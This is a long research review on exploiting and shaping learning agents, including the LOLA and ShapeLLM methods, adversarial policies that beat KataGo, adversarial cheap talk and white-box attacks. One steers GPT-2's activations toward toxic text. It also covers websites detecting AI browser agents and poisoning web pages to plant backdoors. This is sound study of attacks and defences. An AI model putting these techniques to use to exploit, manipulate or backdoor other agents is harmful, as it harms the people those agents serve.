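Choosing by a fair coin flip would earn 5,000 against the same opponent. Hedge earns a little less, but it does well when the environment is not hostile. If the reward is in box B 60% of the time, the coin still earns 5,000, while Hedge earns at least 5,941. Follow the Leader may do even better there, because its regret soon stops growing when the odds are fixed. De Rooij and colleagues combine the two in an algorithm called FlipFlop, whose regret is within a constant factor of both Follow the Leader's regret and the guarantee for a self-tuning version of Hedge.

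### Exploiting a no-regret learner

Hedge is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that its external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In the box game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, knowing the algorithm is therefore almost useless to the opponent. It can be more useful in other games. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare an informed opponent's gains with the *leader's value*, the most it could gain per round by announcing a strategy and letting the learner give its best reply.

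The opponent can get close to the leader's value whichever no-regret algorithm the learner uses. It plays the leader's strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is better for the learner than any other by a clear margin. A no-regret learner will then choose other replies in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is redundant.

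In some games the opponent can earn much more. The following example comes from Deng and colleagues, with 0.1 replacing a number that they let shrink towards zero. The opponent picks the row, the learner picks the column, and the opponent's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's value is 0. The opponent wants the learner to choose Right while it plays Bottom, but if it announces Bottom more than half the time, the learner replies with Middle. If it announces Bottom less than half the time, the opponent loses more than it gains when the learner chooses Right.

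Now suppose the learner always picks the action with the best total so far. The opponent plays Top for 5,000 rounds, and the learner settles on Left, whose total climbs to 500. The opponent then switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 per round, so its total falls to 0 after 500 rounds. At that point, Right has the best total, at 0, because Middle's total fell to -5,000 in the first half and only gets back to 0 at the end of the game. The learner plays Right for the last 4,500 rounds, and the opponent earns 2 each time, 9,000 in all. The learner ends with a total of 0, and no single action would have earned it more, so it has no external regret.

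Deng and colleagues prove that an attack of this kind works on every *mean-based* learner, one that almost never plays an action whose total past payoff is clearly below the best action's. Common versions of Hedge and Follow the Perturbed Leader are mean-based. The opponent needs to know the payoffs and the type of algorithm, but it can write its whole schedule before the first round without observing the learner, so an oblivious adversary could carry out the attack. Braverman and colleagues had earlier found the same weakness in auctions, where a seller can collect more from a mean-based bidder than the best single auction would bring in.

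Finding the best schedule is harder than finding a profitable one. It is a control problem in which the learner's past totals are the state, and the opponent changes that state with its moves. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) lists an efficient solution as an open problem.

### Learners that resist exploitation

In the example, the learner played Right in 4,500 rounds where Middle would have earned it 1 each time. External regret doesn't capture this because it compares the learner only with playing a single action in every round. *Swap regret* compares the learner with every rule that replaces each of its actions separately, such as "play Middle whenever you played Right, and otherwise change nothing". The learner's swap regret is 4,500.

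If the learner's swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the opponent cannot earn more than the leader's value per round in the long run. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) gives the converse, that a no-regret learner no opponent can manipulate must also have no swap regret. Deng and colleagues show that ordinary no-regret learning is enough to limit the opponent to the leader's value when the payoffs always add up to the same number or when the learner has only two actions. The box game meets both conditions.

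There is a good case for using the known method that converts any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) shows that some other algorithm does at least as well as Hedge against every self-interested opponent, and better by an amount proportional to *T* against some. No algorithm improves on a no-swap-regret learner in this way.

The opponent's advantage also depends on what it knows about the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that if the opponent doesn't know which of two payoff tables the learner has, it cannot, in general, secure even the leader's value against every no-regret learner. An informed opponent can also earn less than the leader's value when it faces several learners, as *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows with an example of two no-regret learners.

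### Learning to shape another learner

These opponents follow a hand-designed plan. *Opponent shaping* instead builds the planning into the opponent's own learning rule. The best-known method is LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017).

Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' parameters, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ for their expected returns. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ in the direction that raises *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), as though θ₂ were going to stay where it is. A LOLA learner tries to raise its return after the other player's next update,

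*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = λ × ∂*V*₂/∂θ₂

and λ is the other player's step size. If each player has one parameter and δ is the LOLA learner's own step size, its update is

change in θ₁ = δ × ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁ + δλ × (∂*V*₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the naive update. In the second term, ∂*V*₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the first player would gain from a change in the second player's parameters, and ∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how much the first player can change the gradient the second player follows by changing its own parameters.

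A short exchange shows why this can favour reciprocity. In Foerster and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose player 2 moves first and cooperates with probability *y*, player 1 then returns the favour with probability *x*, and the discount factor is 0.96. Player 1's return is 2*y* − 0.96*xy*, which falls as *x* rises, so a naive player 1 lowers *x*. But player 2 learns to raise *y* whenever *x* is above 0.52, and a LOLA learner takes this into account. At *x* = 0 and *y* = 0.5, the naive term is −0.48δ and the shaping term is 3.84δλ, so a LOLA player 1 learns to return favours if λ is above 0.125.

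Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the full repeated game, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. These are the average payoffs when the learners could calculate their updates exactly:

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

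The LOLA learner does better than the naive learner it shapes, but the naive learner also does better than it would against another naive learner. Two LOLA learners nearly always cooperate, and in a separate set of 50 runs they played consistently with tit-for-tat 81% of the time. A "second-order" learner that anticipated LOLA's own update did not benefit from doing so. It scored −1.17 against a LOLA learner, which is less than LOLA itself scored.

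In its basic form, LOLA uses the other player's exact parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating them from behaviour, in a game where two players collect coins and taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player. About 80% of the coins that LOLA learners collected were their own colour when they had the exact parameters, and about 60% when they had estimates. Naive learners took coins of either colour indiscriminately.

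LOLA also assumes that the other player is naive, which is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent's update assumes it can shape the other agent without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the same reliance on the other player to adapt, and modifies the update to make it stable.

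### Shaping over a whole training run

LOLA looks only one update ahead. Later methods treat the other player's entire course of learning as one long game. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes one such method, M-FOS, in which an outer agent chooses the policy for each episode and the other players update between episodes. The outer agent tries to maximize total reward over many of these updates, and M-FOS outperformed LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A successor, SHAPER, does the same with a single recurrent network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

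Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. Two copies of a 2-billion-parameter model play five episodes of 20 rounds each. The ordinary learner updates after each episode, while the shaper updates only after all five. The shaper's prompt contains the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome, but the shaper has no access to the learner's weights.

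| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it until it was exploiting the learner almost completely. Giving an ordinary learner a similar summary of past moves didn't produce this effect, so the advantage came from training for the long run.

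These losses also show that the learner was weak. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, tossing a coin earns 0 on average, and a no-regret learner such as Hedge would have ended up close to 0 instead of losing nearly 1 per round. The experiment shows that a common way of training language models can leave them open to shaping, but it doesn't show that a good learner would have lost as much. Garcia Segura and colleagues also note that they tested only one small model and restricted it to single-word moves.

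### When shaping produces cooperation

The stag hunt in the table rewards both players most if they hunt together. Without a shaper, 90% of runs settled on each player hunting alone, whereas with one, every run ended with the players hunting together. The shaper was maximising only its own reward in this game too, but here its interests coincided with the learner's.

Cooperation can also emerge when interests conflict, but standard reinforcement learning may not produce it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games. Standard reinforcement learning made them greedy in all three, though they started out inclined to cooperate. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was too trusting.

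Piche and colleagues then used *Advantage Alignment*, a shaping method that is cheap enough for large models. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the policy's average, and ordinary training reinforces actions in proportion to their advantage. For player 1, the method replaces the advantage *A*₁ at step *t* with

*A*₁(*t*) + βγ × *A*₂(*t*) × (discounted sum of player 1's earlier advantages),

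where *A*₂ is the other player's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. If player 1 has been doing well, the extra term reinforces actions that help player 2. If it has been doing badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt player 2. The trained agents earned more together than the greedy ones, and a frozen copy resisted exploitation by a learner that trained against it. The training process needs both players' rewards, although the finished agent doesn't.

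Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that cooperation can emerge without a special shaping rule. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds per episode, half the time against another learning agent and half against a simple strategy chosen at random, without knowing which kind of opponent they faced.

To do well against so many strategies, an agent has to work out its opponent's habits within the episode and adapt to them. That makes it vulnerable to *extortion*, in which the opponent plays so that the agent does best by cooperating, while the opponent takes the larger share. When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. They then trained two extortionists against each other. Each partly succeeded in making the other cooperate, and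 both drifted towards mutual cooperation.

The agents went back to defecting if they trained only against each other. They also defected if they received the opponent's strategy, or a label marking the opponent as a fellow learner, at the start of each episode. In this game, the extra information left both sides worse off because it removed an agent's reason to adapt during play, and with it the mutual pressure that had led to cooperation.

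### Influence through irrelevant observations

An attacker can shape a learner even if it has no move in the game. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) study an adversary that can only append a message to the learner's observation. The message is a fixed function of the current state and doesn't change the rewards or the environment's dynamics. The adversary can't hide any of the original observation, and it sees neither the learner's actions nor its parameters. A real attacker might rent a digital billboard that appears in the training footage of self-driving cars.

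If the learner keeps a separate table entry for every combination of state and message, and its initial policy doesn't depend on the message, the adversary has no influence. Each state always comes with the same message, so the adversary's choice of messages changes only which entries the learner fills in. A neural network is vulnerable because an update for one observation also changes its response to others. Even so, a learner guaranteed to find the best policy in any ordinary decision process will still find it here, though the messages may slow it down.

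The adversary learns about the learner by trial and error. Lu, Willi and colleagues trained a new learner with each candidate message function, measured the learner's performance over the whole run, and adjusted the function to improve the adversary's results. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they trained 8,192 learners in each of 1,024 generations. These 8.4 million training runs took two hours on four graphics processors.

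The results covered three kinds of influence:

- **Harm.** Learners that received hostile messages did far worse than those that received random messages or zeros, in three control tasks and a simplified version of Breakout. In the pole task, updates from the early part of an episode interfered with what the learner needed later on.
- **Help.** Messages designed to assist the learner made it learn faster, and the updates from different parts of an episode supported each other.
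- **Control.** The adversary used one message function during training and another afterwards. In one task, a robot arm learned to reach for a blue circle, but the later messages could direct it to any point the adversary chose. The adversary did nearly as well as an agent that controlled the arm directly, although it had never encountered that particular learner before.

Training with the adversary's messages made learners easier to control because different learners came to respond similarly. In one task, ten learners trained with these messages reacted to later messages strongly and almost identically, while ten trained with random messages reacted weakly and less consistently.

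An adversary that adapted during training did worse than the one with fixed messages, even though it could change its messages at any time and train directly against the current learner. It aimed to hurt the learner's present policy without accounting for how the learner would develop, and the learner eventually ignored the channel. The fixed-message adversary had been selected for its effect on entire training runs. It was trained against learners that used PPO, as did the learners it later attacked, so the results apply most directly to an attacker that knows which algorithm the learner uses.

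As a first defence, Lu, Willi and colleagues recommend removing any inputs that the task doesn't require and that an outsider could control. Automatic filters may struggle to find these inputs, because the adversary's messages depend on the state and so carry information about the task.

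## How much does it help an attacker to see inside a trained agent?

A developer can stop opponents from shaping an agent by freezing its policy after training. But the agent then no longer adapts to its opponents, so an attacker can practise against it until they find an attack that works. Attackers have beaten simulated robots and superhuman Go programs this way without seeing any weights. Seeing the agent's internals mostly shortens the practice, though it can help more when the agent keeps a memory that outsiders don't see.

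### A frozen opponent is part of the environment

In a game between an attacker and a victim, the next state depends on both players' actions:

next state ~ *T*(state, attacker's action, victim's action).

If the victim's policy π never changes, its action in each state is a random draw with fixed probabilities. The attacker can treat that draw as part of the environment's own randomness, which leaves

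next state ~ *T*_π(state, attacker's action).

This is an ordinary Markov decision process with one player, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for a good policy in it. An opponent found this way is called an *adversarial policy*. It may read nothing about the victim during a game, but its training depended on the victim's policy.

Suppose a frozen agent in the box game opens box A 95% of the time. An attacker that can read this policy fills box B from the first round. An attacker that sees only the agent's choices will almost certainly identify the favourite box within ten rounds, and from then on it does just as well.

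The same reasoning applies to larger games. If the victim has no memory, its activations and action probabilities are fixed functions of the current state. An attacker who sees the whole state can therefore learn the best possible reply without looking inside, given enough practice. Inside access can make a better reply possible if the victim has a hidden memory, or if the attacker sees the victim's random draw before responding.

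### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had learned to compete through *self-play*, here meaning training against earlier versions of their opponents. These victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. Each attacker could observe the game but not the victim's internals, and trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's total.

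In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of episodes, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in a contorted position the whole time, and the runner's own policy failed.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a typical starting position. The runner, now unable to see its opponent, beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of episodes, but it did worse than before against the normal blocker. The adversary had evidently been winning mainly by influencing what the runner observed rather than by physical contact.

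An opponent that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of episodes in this game, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win. The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of episodes against two others, less than normal opponents did. Four-legged robots, which have fewer joints for an opponent to observe, were harder to attack than humanoid ones.

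### Beating superhuman Go programs

The robots played below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in *visits* per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

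The attackers could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its weights. When they searched for their own next move, they used the network's outputs to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

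A second attacker, trained against the protected version with 14% of KataGo's training computation, found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This attacker, which human amateurs can beat, won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

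The experiments give mixed evidence on how much the queries helped. The first attacker won 88% of games against KataGo with eight visits when it simulated KataGo's whole search, and 15% when it only queried the network. The second attacker gained nothing from the fuller simulation in tests of up to 128 visits. It won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman programs that it had never practised against, while still predicting their moves with KataGo's network.

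After studying the attacker's games, a Go expert on the team won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without any computer help. Queries and a great deal of computation helped find the weakness, but a person could then exploit it without either.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against a network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slight variation of the same attack.

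*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks from this programme and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that most Go programs use.

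| Target | Search (visits per move) | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Retrained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retrained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against an attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. They differed in details that barely matter to a human defender, such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. One attacker found a new method, which got the December 2023 network to give away two stones in a way that later revived a dead group. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits.

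The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against the final network from the nine rounds, using less than 5% of that network's training computation. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds also showed that blocking a known attack takes relatively little computation, since finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

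None of the three defences withstood newly trained attackers. Tseng and colleagues propose either training against many more attacks, which would require more efficient ways to find them, or replacing self-play with methods that search more systematically for weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the KataGo attack with MADRID, which does not train an attacker but searches for situations that an agent handles badly. Other research from 2025 and 2026 has found the same cycle of repair and renewed attack outside Go.

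### Giving the attacker the target's internal state

The Go attackers could query KataGo's network for its outputs, but they couldn't see how it computed them. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) studied *white-box adversarial policies*, which receive part of the target's internal state at every step.

Their main experiment used a football simulator in which each agent controls a team of 11 players. They trained 20 targets for 50 million steps each, froze them, and trained four kinds of attacker against each target for another 50 million steps. The black-box attacker saw only the pitch. The second kind also received the target's action probabilities and value estimate, the third received the activations of the last layer before the target's outputs, and the fourth received all of these. The value estimate is useful because one side's gain is roughly the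 other's loss, so the attacker can reverse the estimate's sign to gauge its own prospects.

All three white-box attackers learned faster than the black-box one and ended up stronger. The two that saw the activations did best. After 5 million steps they performed as well as the black-box attacker did after 50 million.

This tenfold saving is the best evidence that inside access matters, but its cause is uncertain. The target computed its activations from the same images of the pitch that the attacker saw, so they contained no new facts about the match. They did summarize those images, which the black-box attacker had to learn to interpret from scratch. Another trained agent's activations might have helped an attacker about as much. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the saving came from information about this particular target.

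In the second experiment, the attacker tried to make GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million parameters, write toxic text. GPT-2 produced ten tokens, the attacker altered the activations in one of its layers, and GPT-2 then wrote 15 more. The attacker's reward was a classifier's toxicity score for the result. White-box attackers, which also saw that layer's activations, were ahead after 90,000 steps, but the black-box attackers had caught up by 150,000. Both kinds of attacker could alter the activations, which already requires deep access, so the experiment measured only the added benefit of reading them.

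The third experiment asked whether white-box attackers make better training partners. Simulated robots learned to move while attackers disturbed their actions, and the researchers then tested the robots under 64 combinations of altered mass and friction. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, white-box attackers gave no clear improvement over black-box ones. A workshop version of the study, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman's *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a different learning algorithm and reported small gains:

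| Training | HalfCheetah, average reward | Hopper, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 902 | 673 |
| Black-box attackers | 914 | 645 |
| White-box attackers | 1,019 | 716 |

Of the four comparisons between white-box training and the alternatives, only the comparison with black-box training in Hopper was statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence that seeing inside an agent speeds up attacks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps build sturdier agents.

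Casper and colleagues argue that white-box attacks favour defenders, because developers can always look inside their own agents and outsiders usually can't. They also conclude that auditors who can only query a system may miss flaws. The football result supports this for auditors who can run only a limited number of steps, since a black-box search needed ten times as many steps as the white-box attack to reach the same level.

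### Changing what the agent observes

An attacker who controls a sensor can mislead an agent without playing against it. The environment continues from its true state, but the agent acts on a false observation. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), small changes to the screen image disrupted agents trained with each of three algorithms in four Atari games. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), calculated changes were about ten times as effective as random noise. That study also used the agent's value function to choose when to interfere.

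Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, give a current version of the problem. Their attacker knows the true state *s* and may show the agent any state *s̃* within a fixed distance of it. If the attacker also knows the agent's policy π and its table of values *Q*, it can choose

*s̃* = the permitted state with the lowest *Q*(*s*, π(*s̃*)).

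The attacker works out what the agent would do after each possible false report, looks up how good that action is in the true state, and sends the report that leads to the worst action. For example, the attacker might tell an agent next to a bomb that it is one cell further away, where a step towards the bomb would still be harmless.

An attacker can also learn which reports to send by practising against the frozen agent. Venkatesh and colleagues tested both methods on a Q-learner in a small world with continuous positions and in the task of balancing a pole on a cart. They also tested a *pessimistic* agent, which keeps track of every state it could be in and picks the action with the best worst-case value. The table gives average returns.

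| Task and agent | No attack | Random noise | Attacker that uses *Q* | Attacker that practised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous world, ordinary | 4.1 | 4.3 | −20.8 | −18.1 |
| Continuous world, pessimistic | 3.7 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Pole, ordinary | 500 | 291 | 300 | 300 |
| Pole, pessimistic | 500 | 484 | 459 | 420 |

In the continuous world, an attacker that knew *Q* did about as much damage as one that had practiced for 40,000 steps. In the pole task, neither attacker hurt the ordinary agent more than random noise of the same size did. Both hurt the pessimistic agent somewhat more than noise did, but results varied widely across the five training runs. Inside access also helps only if the attacker uses it to calculate the right thing. Another attack in the continuous world used the network's gradients to make the agent's best action look bad, without checking which action the agent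 would choose instead. It left the ordinary agent's return at 4.1.

The clearest evidence that seeing inside an agent helps an attacker comes from a 5 × 5 grid. An ordinary Q-learner earned about 7 there without an attack and −612 against attackers that had practised on agents of the same type. These attackers saw the agent's true position but not its values. The pessimistic agent earned −159 against attackers with the same limited view, and −435 when they could also see its list of possible positions.

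That list is a memory that the agent's true position does not reveal, so seeing it gave the attackers information they could not have learned from the true position alone, however much they practiced. But an attacker who knew the agent's method could probably reconstruct most of the list by recording its own false reports and the agent's moves. The other attackers kept no such record, which may explain part of the benefit of access.

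The pessimistic agent's protection made it perform much worse on this grid when no attacker was present. It averaged −687 because it could rarely narrow its position to one cell and was too cautious to approach the goal. About 70% of these episodes ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. The protection reduced performance only slightly in the continuous world and not at all in the pole task, though choosing an action in the pole task took about 34 times as long.

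### What practice alone can do

An attacker doesn't necessarily need inside access, or even a role in the victim's task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystander agents that shared the victims' environment but took no direct part in the contest. The bystanders could observe only part of the environment and had no access to the victims' rewards, so they learned from visible signs of failure, such as damage and delay. They reduced the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two driving simulations.

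Most of the damage in these experiments, including the attacks on robots and Go programs, therefore required a lot of practice or many queries, but no access to the victim's weights. Practice takes resources, as does each look at the other player in simulation games. On one StarCraft map, the bystanders needed 2 million episodes, or 18 million when trained with a conventional reward. A company that sells access to its agent could limit the number of queries, and a real car cannot take part in millions of staged near-collisions.

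Seeing inside an agent helps an attacker most when the attacker has little opportunity to practise. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, designed an observation attack on Atari agents for attackers who cannot interact with the environment, and it did more damage than earlier attacks. But keeping an agent's weights secret gives little protection if attackers can practise freely. If the agent runs on a public model, an attacker who identifies the model can practise on a private copy without the developer seeing.

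### Retraining against attackers

The obvious defense is to train the victim against the attack. Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner and cut the adversarial blocker's win rate to about 10%. They then repeated the attack and found a new adversary that beat the retrained runner, this time by physically getting in its way. Since this adversary had to rely on contact, they suggest that further rounds might protect against a wider range of attacks. The nine rounds with KataGo later only partly supported this idea.

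The pattern also appears in a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), retraining cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, and a new attacker then found a different weak point. Training on data collected under attack may achieve even less if the agent still learns and acts in the ordinary way. An agent that Venkatesh and colleagues trained like this averaged −564 on the grid, compared with −612 for the ordinary Q-learner.

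Retraining can also damage normal performance. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) compares ways of training wind-farm controllers against falsified sensor readings. After eight rounds, a controller trained with one method could no longer run the farm properly with accurate readings, while one trained through self-play still could.

A more ambitious defence is to train the agent against many attackers at once, so that it can't specialise in resisting one. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested this in two simple games. The protected agent and a population of *n* opponents took turns learning, and each opponent trained for as many steps as the agent did. Czempin and Gleave then froze the agent and trained new attackers against it.

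In Laser Tag, where two players try to hit each other with light beams, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat agents that had trained by self-play for 25 million. Agents that had trained against populations of 20 to 80 opponents took longer to beat, and larger populations generally gave more protection. In the second game, a pushing contest, new attackers did no better than ordinary self-play opponents against agents trained this way, but populations larger than two did not help significantly more.

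Training takes more steps as the population grows. With 80 opponents, all the agents together trained for about 2 billion steps, while each attacker trained for at most 50 million.

*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that learns to attack other language models while they learn to resist it. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did better mainly against that defender and worse against others, while an attacker trained against nine defenders at once found more varied attacks. Developers who use attackers to find weaknesses therefore have reason to vary the targets as well as the attackers.

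## Can websites recognise an AI agent and respond to it?

A website can often tell that a visitor is an AI agent, and sometimes which model controls it, without access to the model's weights. Some agents identify themselves by name, and the site can recognise others by how they click, type and scroll. It can then block the agent, show it a different page or try to manipulate it.

A website that recognises an AI agent has the weakest kind of access to it, and probably the most common. These agents are programs built on language models that use a web browser on a person's behalf, for example to book a flight. The site has some information about the agent but none about its training, and because the agent's weights usually stay fixed during a visit, there are no updates to steer. The site could influence a later model only if a developer trained that model on recordings of the visit, as in attacks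 that poison web pages to plant a backdoor.

### Telling agents from people

Websites have long tried to separate people from bots, but AI agents fit neither group well. They use real browsers, often on the user's own computer. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary and Osswald (2026) trained two detectors whose only labels were "human" and "bot", and these mistook 39.1% and 34.5% of AI agents for people. Detectors with a third category for agents identified every agent correctly in all 30 runs on the same controlled benchmark.

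In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum. Five commercial agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Manus) and two open-source ones (Browser Use and Skyvern) made 1,000 visits each. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the visitor.

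The researchers measured success by *F1*, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of an agent's visits and rarely mistakes another visitor for that agent. Technical properties of the browser, such as screen size and fonts, gave an average F1 of 0.82 because several agents looked identical on the same machine, while behaviour alone gave more than 0.999.

Mouse movement distinguished agents from people most clearly. An agent's pointer jumped to the spot it clicked, while a person's traced a path. The agents also differed from each other in how they typed. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into fields, and Claude for Chrome normally filled them without any keystrokes. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys, but only 1 to 10 milliseconds apart on average. Some agents scrolled directly to the part of the page they needed, and others moved down in short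 bursts.

These habits come from the way developers built the software, so an update could change them. They also depend on the task. On a task absent from the classifier's training data, the F1 for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser's properties raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97, but some of that gain probably came from recognising the researchers' own computers. The main test included only about 109 human sessions. Even with no false alarms in that many sessions, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 3%, which would be a serious problem for a site that blocks every session it flags.

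Wang and colleagues also turned on the free bot protection from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. It fully blocked only Manus, which identifies itself, while the other six agents finished their tasks. FP-Agent detected all seven. The comparison favours FP-Agent because it had been trained on these seven agents on this same website, whereas Cloudflare's product has to work for all kinds of sites and visitors. Still, the test shows that a site can't rely on agents to identify themselves.

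### Telling one model from another

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could tell apart agents that use the same browser software but different language models. They ran 14 models on four sets of tasks, two answering questions from Wikipedia and two shopping on Amazon. All the models used the same *harness*, the software that shows a model the page and turns its replies into clicks and keystrokes. A script in the page recorded each click, scroll, keypress and change of page, with its timing. The script did not interfere with the agent and had no access to the text the model wrote.

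The headline F1 of 96% was for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. The lowest was 45%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on a set of shopping tasks. Averages over all 14 models ranged from 73% to 79%, compared with about 7% for guessing. More capable models were neither easier nor harder to recognise.

The score depended heavily on how closely the classifier's training data matched the visit:

| Training data | Models | Average F1 | Guessing |
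|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks and harness | 14 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.07 |
| Different tasks on the same website | 14 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| A different website | 14 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |
| Same tasks, different harness | 6 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |
| Same tasks, both harnesses pooled | 6 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.17 |

The classifier therefore recognises a model as it behaves in a particular harness on a particular site. A site owner can largely work within this limit, because they need to recognise agents only on their own site and can collect examples with each common harness. Gathering the recordings for the main experiment took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the commercial models. Retraining the classifier took about three seconds.

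Timing was the strongest clue, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the servers. Nine models ran on the researchers' own hardware and the other five on outside servers. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this for three of the nine by changing the software that served them, and a classifier trained with one program still scored at least 0.83 with the other. Without timing information, it scored about 0.7, compared with 0.33 for guessing. They did not vary the hardware or its location, so the servers may still explain part of the classifier's performance.

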